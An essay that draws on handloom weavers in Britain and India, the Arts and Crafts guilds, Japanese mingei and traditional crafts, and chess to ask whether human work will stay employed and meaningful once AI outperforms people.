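# What human craft after mechanization predicts about meaningful work alongside superhuman AI

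## What it means for a human activity to survive a better machine

For about two centuries, machines have been overtaking people at skilled work and play. Power looms outpaced handloom weavers, quartz watches kept better time than mechanical ones, and computer programs beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 and the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Hand weaving and mechanical watchmaking shrank a great deal, while chess gained players. People still make a living at all three. The question is what these cases predict about human work, and its meaning to the people who do it, once AI does most things better than they can.

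Two hopeful claims about that future rely on cases like these. One is that people will shift their spending to things other people make or perform, which will keep workers employed. The other is that people will find meaning, as chess players do, in activities that machines do better.

The economist Alex Imas argues in *What will be scarce?* for a version of the employment claim, that workers will move into care, teaching, hospitality and craft. In *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, Tom Stafford uses chess to support the claim about meaning, concluding that "sheer performance is not what gives something meaning". Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, takes a similar view in a passage quoted in *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (Manton, 2024).

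### Superhuman AI

A system counts as superhuman AI at an activity if it outperforms the best humans at it, whatever else it can or cannot do. Computers have been superhuman at arithmetic for decades, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise treats superhuman performance task by task. Chess shows how wide the gap can be. Players have Elo ratings, which rise and fall with their results, and Stafford puts the highest human rating ever at 2882 and the best programs above 3600. Under the Elo formula, a player 718 points behind should expect about 1.6 points from a hundred games, though this is a rough guide because programs mostly earn their ratings against other programs. Artificial superintelligence is a much stronger idea, and *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a system more capable than large organisations of people.

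By December 2026 AI had advanced well beyond board games. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's system Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for some 160 years. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) reports that the proof passed its computer checks by the next day. The same week, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models were rapidly getting better at the skills AI research requires, and that these skills were becoming harder to measure. The models' judgment lagged behind these skills. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new tests of AI, the evaluators found none of the tests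 useful.

### Four outcomes

When someone writes that an activity survived, the word can refer to any of four outcomes:

- **Total employment:** how many people do the activity for pay.
- **Income per practitioner:** what each of those people earns from it.
- **Participation:** how many people do it, paid or unpaid.
- **Meaning:** what doing it is worth to the person, pay aside.

Labour statisticians distinguish employment from work. Under standards that their international conference adopted in 2013, which the UN Economic and Social Council (2018) summarises, work covers all productive activity, paid or not, while employment is only "work for pay or profit". Making things for one's own use is one of the five forms of work listed, so a woman who makes bowls for her own kitchen is working but is not employed in pottery. A friendly game of chess produces nothing for anyone to use and presumably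 counts as neither. An activity can therefore disappear from the employment figures while more people do it than ever.

An invented town shows how far the four can diverge. In this town, 100 potters earn an average of £30,000 a year, and another 50 people make pots for pleasure. On average, these 150 people rate how meaningful they find their hours at the wheel as 6 on a scale from 0 to 10. Then a factory opens nearby and sells lighter, stronger bowls at a tenth of the price. Here are three ways the town might look ten years later.

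| | Paid potters | Average income | Everyone who makes pots | Average rating for meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the factory | 100 | £30,000 | 150 | 6 |
| Collectors | 20 | £75,000 | 60 | 6 |
| Evening classes | 10 | £24,000 | 400 | 8 |
| Souvenirs | 150 | £20,000 | 170 | 3 |

Pottery can truthfully be said to survive in all three versions of the town. In the first, the town has become known for signed pieces, which 20 potters sell to collectors. Income per potter has more than doubled, but four in five jobs have gone. In the second, hardly anyone buys local pots, but 390 amateurs love making them, and ten potters get by on teaching the amateurs. In the third, coach parties want handmade mugs to take home. There are more jobs than before the factory came, but the workers make the same mug all day for a third less money.

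In the collectors' version, average earnings can also rise without anyone earning more. Suppose that before the factory came, the 20 best potters already earned £75,000 each and the other 80 averaged £18,750, for an overall average of £30,000. When the 80 leave, the average jumps to £75,000. Ratings of meaning have the same weakness, because the people who answer are the ones who stayed or who took up the craft by choice. The table omits what losing the work meant to the 80 and where they went. Where they went matters for the employment claim, which is about the economy as a whole. Pottery could lose nearly all its jobs without refuting Imas if the potters found work as carers or teachers.

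Stafford opens with the fear that AI will take people's jobs, and replies that more people play and watch chess than ever. That is good news, but it doesn't show much about how many people chess employs or what they earn.

The remedies differ too. *Work and meaning in the age of AI* (2023) notes that policymakers must decide whether to replace only lost income, for instance with a universal basic income, or also to protect jobs because they think work gives people a meaning that nothing else can. A basic income would help the 80 potters pay the rent, but whether it would replace what they got from pottery depends on what that was.

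### What the buyer pays for

People buy some things for what they do and others for their provenance, meaning who made them and how. A columnist in The Irish Times has owned a chopping board of each kind. The first was a cheap one from Ikea. The latest came from a local carpenter at a craft fair, who gave the columnist his contact details in case the board warped or needed sanding. Both boards are for chopping vegetables, so any extra value in the second comes mostly from the carpenter who made it.

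Builders buy cement almost purely for use. They want it to set hard, and if a plant with no workers sells cement that sets equally hard for less, they will buy it. By contrast, Philip Trammell points out in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) that employing human performers is part of what it means to put on a concert, and would remain so even if robots could play just as well and reproduce the wrong notes. Trammell calls a good or service human-intrinsic if its value to the buyer depends partly on a human having made or performed it.

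People value most goods partly for the product itself and partly for the human work behind it, and different buyers can weigh the two differently for the same bowl. One way to measure the value a buyer places on the human work is to keep the object the same and change only what the buyer knows about it. If someone would pay £40 for a bowl believing that a potter made it, but £15 for the identical bowl on learning that a machine did, then £25 of the price was for the potter's work.

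Some premiums for provenance don't go to human work. Trammell observes that some people might pay a little extra for Coca-Cola Original because generations have enjoyed the taste. Machines can bottle it, so a product's history can keep its price higher without employing anyone. Only the premium people pay for human involvement itself supports the employment claim.

Provenance is also harder to check than usefulness. A builder soon finds out whether cement has set, but a buyer usually cannot tell who made a bowl, a song or a letter, and has to take someone's word for it. The Irish Times column cites research in which people thought worse of a sender on learning that AI had written the message, but showed no suspicion when nobody mentioned AI. So people who sincerely want human work can buy a machine's without knowing it, and the human maker loses the sale. Some illustrators have begun filming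 themselves at work for their customers, which seems sensible but adds to the cost of every picture.

Sometimes even the buyer has not decided whether it is paying for a result or a human feat, because it did not have to choose when only people could produce the result. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis. According to Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, the institute now has a proof but had not decided as of early December whether to pay. Its president, Martin Bridson, says that the rules date from before AI. The money is due if the prize was for the proof, but if it was for a human feat, it matters how much of the work Alpöge did and how much Claude did.

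Imas describes something similar in ordinary goods before factories, when customers knew their weaver and their baker, and the maker was part of what they bought. Factories split the craft into standard steps and produced commodities, goods whose value doesn't depend on who made them. Genewein and colleagues expect the mental work that today's AI can do to become a commodity too. If they are right, people who now sell that work for its usefulness will have to compete with machines on price, and the employment claim will then depend on what buyers will pay for a person's involvement.

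The labour share is the fraction of national income paid for work rather than to owners of capital such as machines, buildings and companies. It can fall while wages rise. For example, workers in a country might receive £60 billion of its £100 billion income. If automation raises that income to £1,000 billion and the same number of workers then receive £100 billion, their pay rises by two-thirds, but the labour share falls from 60 per cent to 10. Trammell expects the share to approach zero in the long run and takes no position on whether wages will rise. Imas accepts that the share may fall but expects it to remain substantial.

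The labour share also doesn't show how income is divided among workers. Trammell notes that it could stay well above zero because of a few top entertainers while typical wages fell to a tiny fraction of national income. The whole country would then resemble the collectors' version of the pottery town.

### What the worker wants from the work

Makers, like buyers, differ in what they value. Some work is worth doing for its product and some for its own sake. A rough test is whether the person would accept the finished result and skip the effort. Someone who carries water home from a well would be glad to have a tap, but someone halfway through a crossword does not want to be given the answers.

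An activity's economic value and its personal meaning can each exist without the other. Tourists in a souvenir town might pay extra for a mug because a person made it, even though that person would rather be elsewhere. A club chess player has no customers but still has an evening worth having. Evidence that people will pay for human work therefore doesn't show that the work is meaningful to those who do it, or vice versa.

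A better machine can change an activity that people do for its own sake, even though a crossword is no worse because a computer could fill it in. In *Our Deep Blue Obsolescence*, published in Persuasion, Sam Kahn recalls that the best part of tournament chess used to come after the game, when the two players argued over what they should have done and anyone in the room could join in. At a recent tournament, Kahn's opponent typed their game into a chess program soon after they finished, and what had felt like a thrilling draw became a list of blunders. Kahn still plays for the process, yet thinks "the fun has gone out of it". This is one player's experience, and plenty of others may like having the answer at once. But attendance figures would not show this loss of enjoyment, since Kahn still plays.

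Chess is also an easy test of the claim about meaning, because nobody ever needed the moves. Much work matters to people partly because others need what it produces. If a machine came to nurse patients better than nurses do, the patients would gain, and a nurse might be happy for them and still miss being needed. Research can bring the same mix of gain and loss. A mathematician who had spent years on the Riemann hypothesis may have wanted both to understand why it is true and to be the person who proved it. The November proof ended the second hope but has only begun to fulfill the first, because it runs to about 17 million lines of computer code that mathematicians are still trying to understand.

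## Handloom weavers in Britain and India

British handloom weavers went through mechanization twice. In the late eighteenth century, machines took over spinning, the step that turns raw cotton into yarn, and the weavers prospered. A generation later, machines took over weaving, and the weavers' pay collapsed. In India, millions of people still weave by hand, and most earn very little.

### Why spinning machines helped weavers

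Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) report in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took over 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s, but 300 hours with the machines of about 1795. Yarn became cheap and the British cotton trade boomed. Power looms were not yet serious competition, so weavers had to make nearly all the extra cloth on handlooms. By one estimate, they earned 40 shillings (£2) for a four-day week between 1780 and 1800.

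Those earnings drew people into weaving. A loom cost little, the trade was easy to learn, and a whole family could do it at home, so many former spinners took it up.

The power loom then mechanized weaving, the one step still done by hand. The first power looms were hardly faster than handlooms, but by the mid-1820s they could weave up to seven and a half times as fast, and a boy minding two of them could produce as much cloth as 15 weavers working at home. The best estimates of what happened to the weavers come mostly from parliamentary inquiries and wage series that George Wood compiled in 1910.

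| Year | Handloom weavers in cotton | Average weekly earnings | Power looms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | 20s | very few |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 8s 3d | 14,150 |
| 1830 | 240,000 | 6s 3d | about 100,000 (1833) |

The number of weavers stayed high into the early 1830s and then fell fast, to about 43,000 by 1850 in Wood's series. Merchants paid by the piece, so weavers could make up for some of the fall in rates by working longer, and by the 1830s they reportedly worked 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week. A parliamentary committee of 1835 calculated how much flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat a weaver's weekly income would buy. The average across the four fell from 281 pounds of food around 1800 to 103 pounds around 1820.

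The power loom can't explain all of this. Piece rates for muslin in Bolton were already dropping after 1800, when factories wove almost nothing. The 14,150 power looms of 1820 would have matched about 106,000 handlooms even if all of them had been as fast as the best ones of the mid-1820s, so hand weavers were still making most of the cloth. Crowding probably caused much of the early decline, because the number of weavers had more than doubled since 1788. Acemoglu and Johnson call the weavers skilled artisans in one place but describe weaving as easily learned in another, which fits the crowding better.

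Historians disagree more about the details of the weavers' collapse than about whether it happened. In his 1969 history of the handloom weavers, Duncan Bythell warns that the early headcounts are rough and that weavers petitioning parliament had reason to exaggerate their misery, but he still calls the fall in their pay rates "spectacular". Robert Allen and Gregory Clark have built rival price indexes for the period, and the choice between them strongly affects whether British workers in general appear to have been gaining before the 1820s. On either index, the weavers' real earnings more than halved between 1806 and 1820.

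### Why weavers stayed

In 1806 a handloom weaver earned about twice as much as a cotton factory worker. By 1820 the factory worker earned 10s 4d a week, a quarter more than the weaver. Yet the number of weavers had kept rising.

One explanation is that they valued their independence. A weaver at home chose when to start and how hard to work, and sold cloth rather than hours. The historian E.P. Thompson describes loom-shops where children wound bobbins, families ate together when they chose, and people talked and sang as they worked. Thompson writes that a weaver who entered a mill fell "from a self-motivated man, however poor, to a servant or a 'hand'". David Landes and Eric Hobsbawm also thought many weavers accepted worse pay to stay out of the factories.

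Bythell puts more weight on the lack of other work. In 1820 cotton factories employed about 11,000 people in weaving. Even if all those jobs had gone to hand weavers, more than 95 per cent of hand weavers would still have been at their handlooms. Factory owners also preferred women and children, who were cheaper and easier to control, and spinning had already been mechanized.

Bythell seems right about the years before 1820, because weavers could not turn down jobs that didn't exist. Thompson's explanation is somewhat stronger for the years after. Factories hired on a large scale in the 1820s, and over 200,000 people were still weaving by hand in the early 1830s, though a man of fifty might have had little chance of a factory job even then. The gap in pay is therefore a poor measure of how much weavers valued their independence, because it combines the pay they would have given up to keep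 their way of life with the pay they had no choice about losing.

### What Acemoglu and Johnson conclude

Acemoglu and Johnson use the weavers' story to argue against what they call the productivity bandwagon, the belief that whatever raises output per worker will eventually raise wages too. The economist David Ricardo held something like this view, and told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to his *Principles* retracting that claim. The MIT Stone Center's summary of the paper (2026) says Ricardo changed his mind because he saw the weavers' wages collapse. In the paper, Acemoglu and Johnson call this link only likely, and note that nobody has found the moment when he changed his mind.

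Their argument depends on the difference between the average worker's output and what one more worker would add. A factory full of power looms produces a lot of cloth per person, but demand for labour depends on what the owner would gain by hiring another weaver, which may be almost nothing. Automation therefore raises wages only if something else happens too. The cheaper product may sell so well that firms hire for the steps they have not automated, as happened with spinning. Or new technology may create new tasks for people, as the railways and heavy industry did later in the century. Neither did much for cotton workers in the 1810s. Average weekly pay across the cotton industry, including both weavers and factory hands, fell from 16s 8d in 1806 to 9s in 1820, while output boomed.

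Workers also need the power to claim a share. The law barred British workers from bargaining collectively, and fewer than one man in ten could vote. Factory owners had an understanding not to hire workers who had quit another mill nearby. Acemoglu and Johnson draw on Thompson because wage figures don't measure everything the weavers lost. Even a weaver who moved to a mill for better pay gave up control of the working day. Acemoglu and Johnson expect AI to do similar harm if employers use it mainly to replace people and to watch those who remain, but they insist that employers and governments can choose otherwise.

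The episode shows that wages can lag behind productivity for a very long time. Most economic historians agree that British real wages rose steadily from the mid or late 1830s, but by then someone who took up weaving in 1806 was most of the way through a working life. The recovery depended on tasks that machines could not yet do. If AI can do both the new tasks and the old ones, wages can't recover that way, and workers will depend on buyers who want human work. British weavers had few such buyers, because most of their cloth was a commodity.

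### India's millions of weavers

India's Fourth All India Handloom Census counted 3.52 million handloom workers in 2019–20, 72 per cent of them women. The total is more than ten times as many as Britain ever had in cotton. About 2.67 million of the Indian workers weave, and the rest do jobs such as winding and dyeing yarn. The government still uses these figures, for instance in the Press Information Bureau's *National Handloom Day 2026* (2026).

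The true number of people who live by weaving may be much smaller than the census count. *Counting Handloom Weavers in India*, from the Delhi economics institute NCAER, compares the census with India's general labour survey. The labour survey gives only 1.45 million weavers, even with power-loom weavers included, and surveys of businesses give 1.38 million. The labour survey can miss migrants, but census-takers look for households that own looms and ask about weaving over the past year, so they probably count many people who weave only occasionally. *Payakaraopeta Saris Win Markets, Weavers Lose Out* (Aruna, 2026) reports on a visit to a sari cooperative in Andhra Pradesh where 24 women weave in the building every day and 292 other members contribute from time to time.

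The pay is low on any of these counts. In the census, about two-thirds of weaver households had incomes under ₹5,000 a month. The Week's *Bandhej, Ikkat and Zari are everywhere, but India’s artisans are struggling* (2026) quotes a 2021 interview in which a weaver in Pochampally, a town known for its patterned silk, described working 10 to 12 hours a day for ₹9,500 a month.

The newest large survey, the Institute for Human Development and Crafts Council of India's *Economics of Indian Craft* (2026), covered 4,659 craft businesses in five states between late 2023 and early 2025. It found that handloom and handicraft workers added value of about ₹84,000 each per year, or ₹270 (around $3) per working day. ThePrint's *India’s handicraft sector employs 1.13 crore but workers earn just Rs 270* (2026) reports this as a wage, but value added also has to cover rent, interest and the owner's income,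 so average pay can't be higher than ₹270 and is probably lower. Even ₹270 is well below the legal minimum daily wage. That minimum has not protected most weavers, because the Minimum Wages Act did not apply to weaving, which the Ministry of Textiles told parliament is mainly a household activity.

Government schemes do raise weavers' earnings, but sometimes they also lengthen working hours. According to the Press Information Bureau, weavers who got subsidised worksheds increased their average daily earnings by 42 per cent, from ₹328 to ₹465, while their working hours rose by 60 per cent. If both figures are daily averages, they were earning about 11 per cent less per hour than before. Electronic jacquards, which control the threads digitally so that a weaver can make intricate patterns faster, look better. The average monthly income of weavers who got them rose from ₹9,600 to ₹15,000, though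 the machine now does part of the work that once required the weaver's skill.

### Reserved cloth and the Handloom Mark

Some of these jobs exist because the law bars anyone from making certain cloth on power looms. India has reserved some textiles for handlooms since 1950, and after repeated court challenges parliament passed a separate law for the policy, *The Handlooms (Reservation of Articles for Production) Act, 1985*. Apparel Resources lists the 11 kinds of cloth it now covers, which include certain saris, towels, blankets and shawls. Anyone who weaves them on a power loom risks up to three months in prison, a fine of ₹10,000 to ₹25,000 per loom, or both, and the government can confiscate the loom. The minister who introduced the bill acknowledged that handlooms were at a technological disadvantage in an open market.

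The Ministry of Textiles told parliament that inspectors checked 397,777 power looms in the financial year 2024–25 and filed 57 cases. Technical Textiles' *Powerloom Sector in India's Textiles* reports that India had about 2.4 million power looms at the last national survey in 2013, so inspectors checked roughly one loom in six. They filed about one case for every 7,000 looms checked, which could mean that owners obey the law or that inspectors rarely catch those who break it.

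The Handloom Mark, launched in 2006, is a label that assures buyers a cloth is handwoven, so it helps weavers only if buyers care about provenance. By June 2026 the government had issued 29,402 registrations, and 815 shops sold cloth carrying the label. A registration can cover a whole cooperative, but 815 shops is very few for a country of India's size. The reservation law, by contrast, helps weavers even when the buyer just wants a towel, because it takes the power-loom version off the market. India's 3.5 million handloom workers are therefore weaker evidence for the employment claim than they seem. Some have jobs because people want handmade cloth and others because the law forbids the alternative, and the census doesn't show how many are in each group.

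Imitators get around both measures. In ikat, weavers dye the pattern into the yarn before weaving it, which takes weeks. In *The human thread* (Priya, 2026), Akula Charan Nandi, an ikat producer from Odisha, complains that cheap power-loom prints copy his village's patterns and confuse buyers about what handmade cloth is worth. In the five-state survey, 23 per cent of craft businesses in Rajasthan and 12 per cent in Assam named copying as a problem.

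### Did richer customers bring handweaving back?

A defender of the employment claim who explains artisans' decline much as Imas does might reply that weavers lost business because their customers could barely afford a shirt and bought the cheapest one. On this view, people should return to handwoven cloth as they grow richer.

Rising incomes did not sustain demand for handwoven cloth in Britain, at least not for ordinary cotton. Real wages were rising steadily by the late 1830s, just as the number of handloom weavers was plunging. But plain cotton is the product for which richer buyers have the least reason to want a human maker, so this is weak evidence about finer cloth.

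India is a better test because many of its handlooms make ornate saris. Indian incomes grew strongly in the 2010s, but the number of handloom workers fell 19 per cent from one census to the next, from 4.33 million to 3.52 million. The average worker put in more days a year, 208 instead of 183, so the total days worked fell by only about 8 per cent.

The five-state survey asked businesses how their production had changed over ten years. Its "handloom" category includes more than weaving. In Rajasthan, 85 per cent of the businesses in it do tie-dye, and in West Bengal 65 per cent do embroidery with metallic thread. Tamil Nadu and Assam are the states where most of them weave. In Tamil Nadu, where 81 per cent make saris, 66 per cent reported a decline and 2 per cent reported growth. In Assam, which specialises in a traditional two-piece dress, 50 per cent reported a decline and 13 per cent reported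 growth. Rajasthan's tie-dyers were evenly split. So sari production did not recover in Tamil Nadu, even though saris seem like a natural luxury. Covid and a tax reform hit small producers during those years and may have caused some of the decline.

Foreign buyers in rich countries have not made up the difference. India exported handloom goods worth ₹13.3 billion in the year to March 2026, with the United Arab Emirates and the United States among the main destinations. That is about ₹3,800 for the year for each worker in the census, before deducting the cost of yarn and any middleman's share.

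Some customers do pay a lot for handweaving. ThePrint gives the example of a silk Kanjivaram sari that takes a month to weave and sells for ₹30,000, of which the weaver gets no more than ₹7,000. Part of the rest pays for the silk and the running of the shop, but the weaver has little power to bargain for a larger share. In Tamil Nadu 62 per cent of handloom businesses get most of their raw material from a master weaver, contractor or other supplier, and in Uttar Pradesh 97 per cent do. Many also sell their cloth through such people, who may be the only ones who know what the final customer would pay. In Odisha, Nandi stopped working for a daily wage and set up his own business after a charity trained him in design and marketing.

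## Arts and Crafts workshops in Britain and traditional crafts in Japan

British hand weaving was nearly over by 1853, when the art critic John Ruskin argued that people should prefer imperfect handmade things for the sake of the workers who made them. His followers started the Arts and Crafts movement, which reached its height around 1900. Japan had a comparable movement from the 1920s, and its government has supported traditional crafts since 1974. Handmade goods gained considerable prestige in both countries, but this did not create many secure jobs.

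### What Ruskin and Morris argued

Ruskin made the argument in "The Nature of Gothic", a chapter of *The Stones of Venice* that appears in shortened form as Church Life Journal's *The Nature of Gothic and Modern Oblivion*. It defends the crude goblins and stiff statues on medieval cathedrals. To Ruskin they showed that the masons had been free to invent, while the flawless mouldings in a Victorian living room showed that the workmen had not. The argument has four premises:

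1. A person can work with a tool's precision or can think about the work, but not both. A man who copies lines perfectly will hesitate and make mistakes if you ask him to invent a better one.
2. Thinking is better for him, even if the product is worse.
3. Pay can't make up for thoughtless work. Ruskin believed that workers envied the rich because they had "no pleasure in the work by which they make their bread".
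4. Buyers share the responsibility, because employers divide work into mindless steps to give them cheap and perfectly finished goods.

Ruskin concludes that buyers should judge a product partly by what making it does to the maker, and should give up any beauty or cheapness that depends on degrading work.

The first premise is too strong. A cabinetmaker cutting a dovetail joint has to be precise and think. Ruskin's evidence about medieval masons also comes from their carvings, which can't show whether they enjoyed the work. Some historical evidence counts against the third premise. Rowbotham, in *Arts, Crafts & Socialism*, writes that when British and American workers gained real bargaining power in the late 1930s, they used it to get money and leisure and did not ask for more enjoyable work. Perhaps they disagreed with Ruskin, or perhaps employers would negotiate only over pay and hours.

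Ruskin objected to people doing machine-like work. If a machine makes a bowl without a human operator, making it degrades nobody, so his argument gives the buyer no reason to avoid it. The potter who would have enjoyed making the bowl still loses something, but Ruskin's objection doesn't cover that loss.

William Morris, a designer and socialist, took up the argument in the 1880s in "Useful Work versus Useless Toil" (Marxists Internet Archive). Morris thought work was worth doing if it offered hope of rest afterwards, a product worth having, and pleasure in the work itself. To make work pleasant, he wanted short hours, decent surroundings and variety, and suggested that a man could easily learn at least three crafts. The work also had to be obviously useful, unless someone chose it as a pastime. That exception covers chess and amateur pottery but not a job that exists only to keep somebody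 occupied.

Morris blamed the profit system more than machinery. He wrote that so-called labour-saving machines had turned skilled workers into unskilled ones and made everybody's work more intense. He thought a socialist society would use the same machines to get through unpleasant jobs quickly. He guessed that people would later give up some machines because they would find they liked handwork better. He accepted that pleasant work would take longer, and thought people free to choose would accept that too.

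### Morris's customers and machines

Morris had run a decorating business since founding it with friends in 1861. It sold wallpaper, textiles, furniture and stained glass, mainly to churches and wealthy households. According to one later account, he exclaimed while decorating an ironmaster's house that he spent his life "ministering to the swinish luxury of the rich".

The firm did not make everything by hand, either. Outside manufacturers wove many of its carpets on power looms. At its own works at Merton Abbey, south of London, weavers used Jacquard looms, whose punched cards controlled the pattern, so the weavers had no say in it. The painter Edward Burne-Jones drew most of the figures for the stained glass and tapestries, and other people worked from his drawings. Merton Abbey was by most accounts a pleasant place to work, but many of its workers were carrying out someone else's design,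 which Ruskin had complained of.

Slow methods and decent wages made the workshops' goods expensive. Rowbotham calls this the movement's Achilles heel, because working-class people could not afford the goods. Ruskin had asked buyers to pay more for the maker's sake, but in practice this meant there could be only as many makers as the well-off would support.

### Ashbee's Guild of Handicraft

C. R. Ashbee, a young architect, wanted to give satisfying work to people in the slums of east London. He had been teaching a class on Ruskin at Toynbee Hall, a settlement in Whitechapel where graduates lived among the poor. In December 1887 he took his plan for a craft guild to Morris, who scornfully dismissed it because he thought such a small experiment could do nothing for the unemployed.

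Ashbee went ahead in June 1888, starting the Guild of Handicraft with five members by Rowbotham's count, or four members and £50 according to The Victorian Web. One early recruit, William Hardiman, had been earning 15 shillings a week pushing a cat's-meat barrow. *A Visit to Essex House*, an 1898 article in the art magazine *The Studio*, records eight guildsmen after a year, and about seventy pupils in the attached school. The Guild soon took over a large house in Mile End and became known across Europe and America for its silverware, jewellery and furniture.

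The members ran the Guild of Handicraft as a co-operative, but Ashbee did much of the designing. He had not trained as a silversmith, and this caused problems for the silversmiths who made the pieces. One of them, George Hart, was still complaining about Ashbee's impractical designs when Rowbotham interviewed him in the late 1960s.

In 1902 Ashbee moved the whole Guild to Chipping Campden, a small town in the Cotswolds, to give the craftsmen a healthier life. Court Barn's *C.R. Ashbee and the Guild* counts 50 guildsmen, who with their families came to about 150 people. *Christmas Mumming in a North Cotswold Town* (Fees, 1988) puts this at just under a tenth of the town's population. The Guild set up its workshops in a disused silk mill, and Ashbee built a swimming pool, opened a craft school and put on Elizabethan plays. At its largest the Guild had just over seventy workers.

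Sales began to fall in about 1904, and the Guild was making losses by 1905. It was liquidated in the autumn of 1907, according to King's College, Cambridge's online exhibition about Ashbee, or in 1908, according to Court Barn. A few craftsmen stayed and worked under their own names, among them Hart and the carver Alec Miller. Most had to return to the city to look for work. An American millionaire, Joseph Fels, bought the Guild's land so that a looser association could carry on, and its members last met in January 1919.

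### Imitators and amateurs

Ashbee blamed the failure partly on machine-made imitations. The Guild left hammer marks on its silver to show that it was handmade. The London shop Liberty & Co. sold a rival range called Cymric that had hammer marks too. Shirley Bury, quoted by The Victorian Web, explains that the makers spun most of the hollow pieces, such as jugs and teapots, or stamped them out with dies. Sometimes they cut the marks into the die, and sometimes they hammered the surface to tidy it after stamping. Cymric silver wasn't cheap, but it cost less than the Guild's. Liberty's customers evidently liked the look of handwork, and many either didn't know or didn't mind that a machine had done most of the work. Ashbee also complained that buyers had turned to antiques, many of which were fakes newly made in factories.

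Ashbee also complained about amateurs, especially the well-off women he called "dear Emilys" (*Early Craft Education and the Endeavour of C.R. Ashbee*, 2005). In a diary entry quoted in Nuttall's *Women Bookbinders*, he says the Guild's men were "rightly nervous" of the lady amateur, who was "perpetually tingling to sell her work". Many people objected that such women charged much less than men for equivalent pieces.

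Suppose a silversmith needs 40 shillings a week to support a family and takes half a week to make a brooch. He has to charge at least 20 shillings plus the cost of the silver. Someone with a private income who enjoys making brooches may happily accept five. She can undercut him even if she works more slowly, because she would have spent the time on it anyway. Many of today's online craft sellers also have another income. This kind of undercutting could happen on a much larger scale if AI made societies rich enough to pay everyone a basic income. More people would probably make things, and fewer could make a living by selling them.

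It is hard to say how much damage the amateurs did, because the complaint comes largely from Ashbee and no sales figures support it. Fees warns that Ashbee edited his journals into an argument for the Campden experiment. In *Between Art and Commerce*, Zoë Thomas (2020) argues that men like Ashbee dismissed the movement just as women were gaining a larger part in it, and that chauvinism influenced their judgment. Thomas studied women who ran their own craft businesses, including about a third of the roughly sixty members of the Women's Guild of Arts. They often sold at lower prices and wrote manuals for beginners. A growing number of people could afford a necklace or a bound book, even though few could afford an Arts and Crafts house. The businesses Ashbee saw as unfair competition could therefore reach customers his own Guild had priced out.

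The timing suggests that the move to Campden also mattered. The Guild was prospering in London when Liberty's imitations were already on sale and amateurs were already at work. In Campden it had to pay for the move and then for sending its goods back to London to sell. Court Barn adds that a country workshop was less able to respond when orders fell, and Rowbotham thinks the Guild's size contributed to the collapse.

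But staying in a city did not guarantee survival. *Indian Summer* (Peart, 2020) describes the Birmingham Guild of Handicraft, which modelled itself on Ashbee's. Local factories sold similar-looking metalware for about half the price, and the managing director had been relying on orders from his wife's relatives and their friends. After a merger in 1906 the guild began to make metalwork for large buildings, such as gates and screens, but it still went into liquidation in 1909 with debts of £2,772. New investors revived it, and it then did very well by giving up most of its original aims. During the First World War it made aircraft parts and, according to *Flight Magazine*, became the largest producer of exhaust manifolds in the country.

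Teaching was another way to earn a living from craft. The School of Art Wood-Carving in London had 375 students in 1892, many of them amateurs who came back repeatedly. *Early Craft Education and the Endeavour of C.R. Ashbee* quotes *The Studio*'s estimate that a woman could earn £1 to £5 a week by teaching carving, while fine carving paid well only if the buyer was rich.

By 1911 Ashbee had changed his mind about machines, writing that machine-made things could be beautiful in their own way and that the community needed standardised goods.

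### Cheap craft for everyday use in Japan

The Japanese critic Yanagi Sōetsu thought Morris had gone wrong by making artists' work for people with money. In the mid-1920s Yanagi and two potters, Hamada Shōji and Kawai Kanjirō, coined the word *mingei*, meaning the crafts of ordinary people. Yanagi admired rice bowls, teapots, baskets and work clothes that unknown craftspeople had made in large numbers, for daily use, at prices ordinary households could pay. In 1936 he opened a museum for such objects in Tokyo.

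Yanagi also disagreed with Ruskin about repetition. One of his favourite examples was Minagawa Masu, an elderly woman in the pottery town of Mashiko who painted the same landscape on hundreds of teapots a day. Ruskin might have called her an animated tool. Yanagi thought the repetition had freed her from self-consciousness, and that this freedom made the teapots beautiful. She was paid for each pot, so her speed may have had more to do with earning a living. We can't tell from either writer's theory whether she enjoyed the work.

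The mingei ideal depended on cheap labour. Once Japanese wages rose and factories began making plastic and enamel goods, handmade buckets and bowls were no longer the cheap option. Mingei became fashionable after the Second World War, and city people bought as decoration the kinds of things their grandparents had used in the kitchen. Collectors paid high prices for Hamada's pots even though he left them unsigned. In 1955 the government made Hamada one of its first Living National Treasures, a title for masters of traditional arts that Kawai declined.

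### Why official recognition didn't stop the decline

A 1974 law lets Japan's government designate a product as a traditional craft. A product qualifies if it is mainly for everyday use and is made by a local industry of some size, with the main steps done by hand using techniques and materials that go back about a century. Designation brings an official mark and subsidies for training and publicity. By the mid-2020s the government had designated more than 240 crafts, including lacquerware, pottery, paper, kimono silk and kitchen knives.

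The industries on the list still shrank by more than four-fifths in both output and employment. According to Japan's economy ministry, their annual output peaked at about ¥540 billion in 1983 and fell to about ¥87 billion in 2020. The number of workers fell from about 288,000 in 1979 to about 54,000 in 2020. Output per worker, before paying for materials, was about ¥1.6 million in 2020, compared with at least ¥1.9 million in 1983. The remaining workers were therefore selling less on average, unlike in the collectors' version of the pottery town, where the few remaining makers do well.

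The main reason is probably that the law helps producers more than it creates customers. Families stopped wearing kimono and moved into flats with no room for a large household altar or a lacquer dinner service. Trade estimates suggest the kimono market fell from around ¥1.8 trillion in the early 1980s to below ¥300 billion by 2020. An official mark can assure buyers that a kimono is genuine, but it doesn't give them more occasions to wear one. Unlike India's reservation law, Japan's law leaves shoppers free to buy the factory version. It also makes costs hard to cut, because a producer who mechanises the main steps loses the designation.

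Prestige helps only a few people. Japan has a little over a hundred Living National Treasures at a time, including actors and musicians. Their work can sell for high prices, but this does little to help a workshop that makes ordinary soup bowls.

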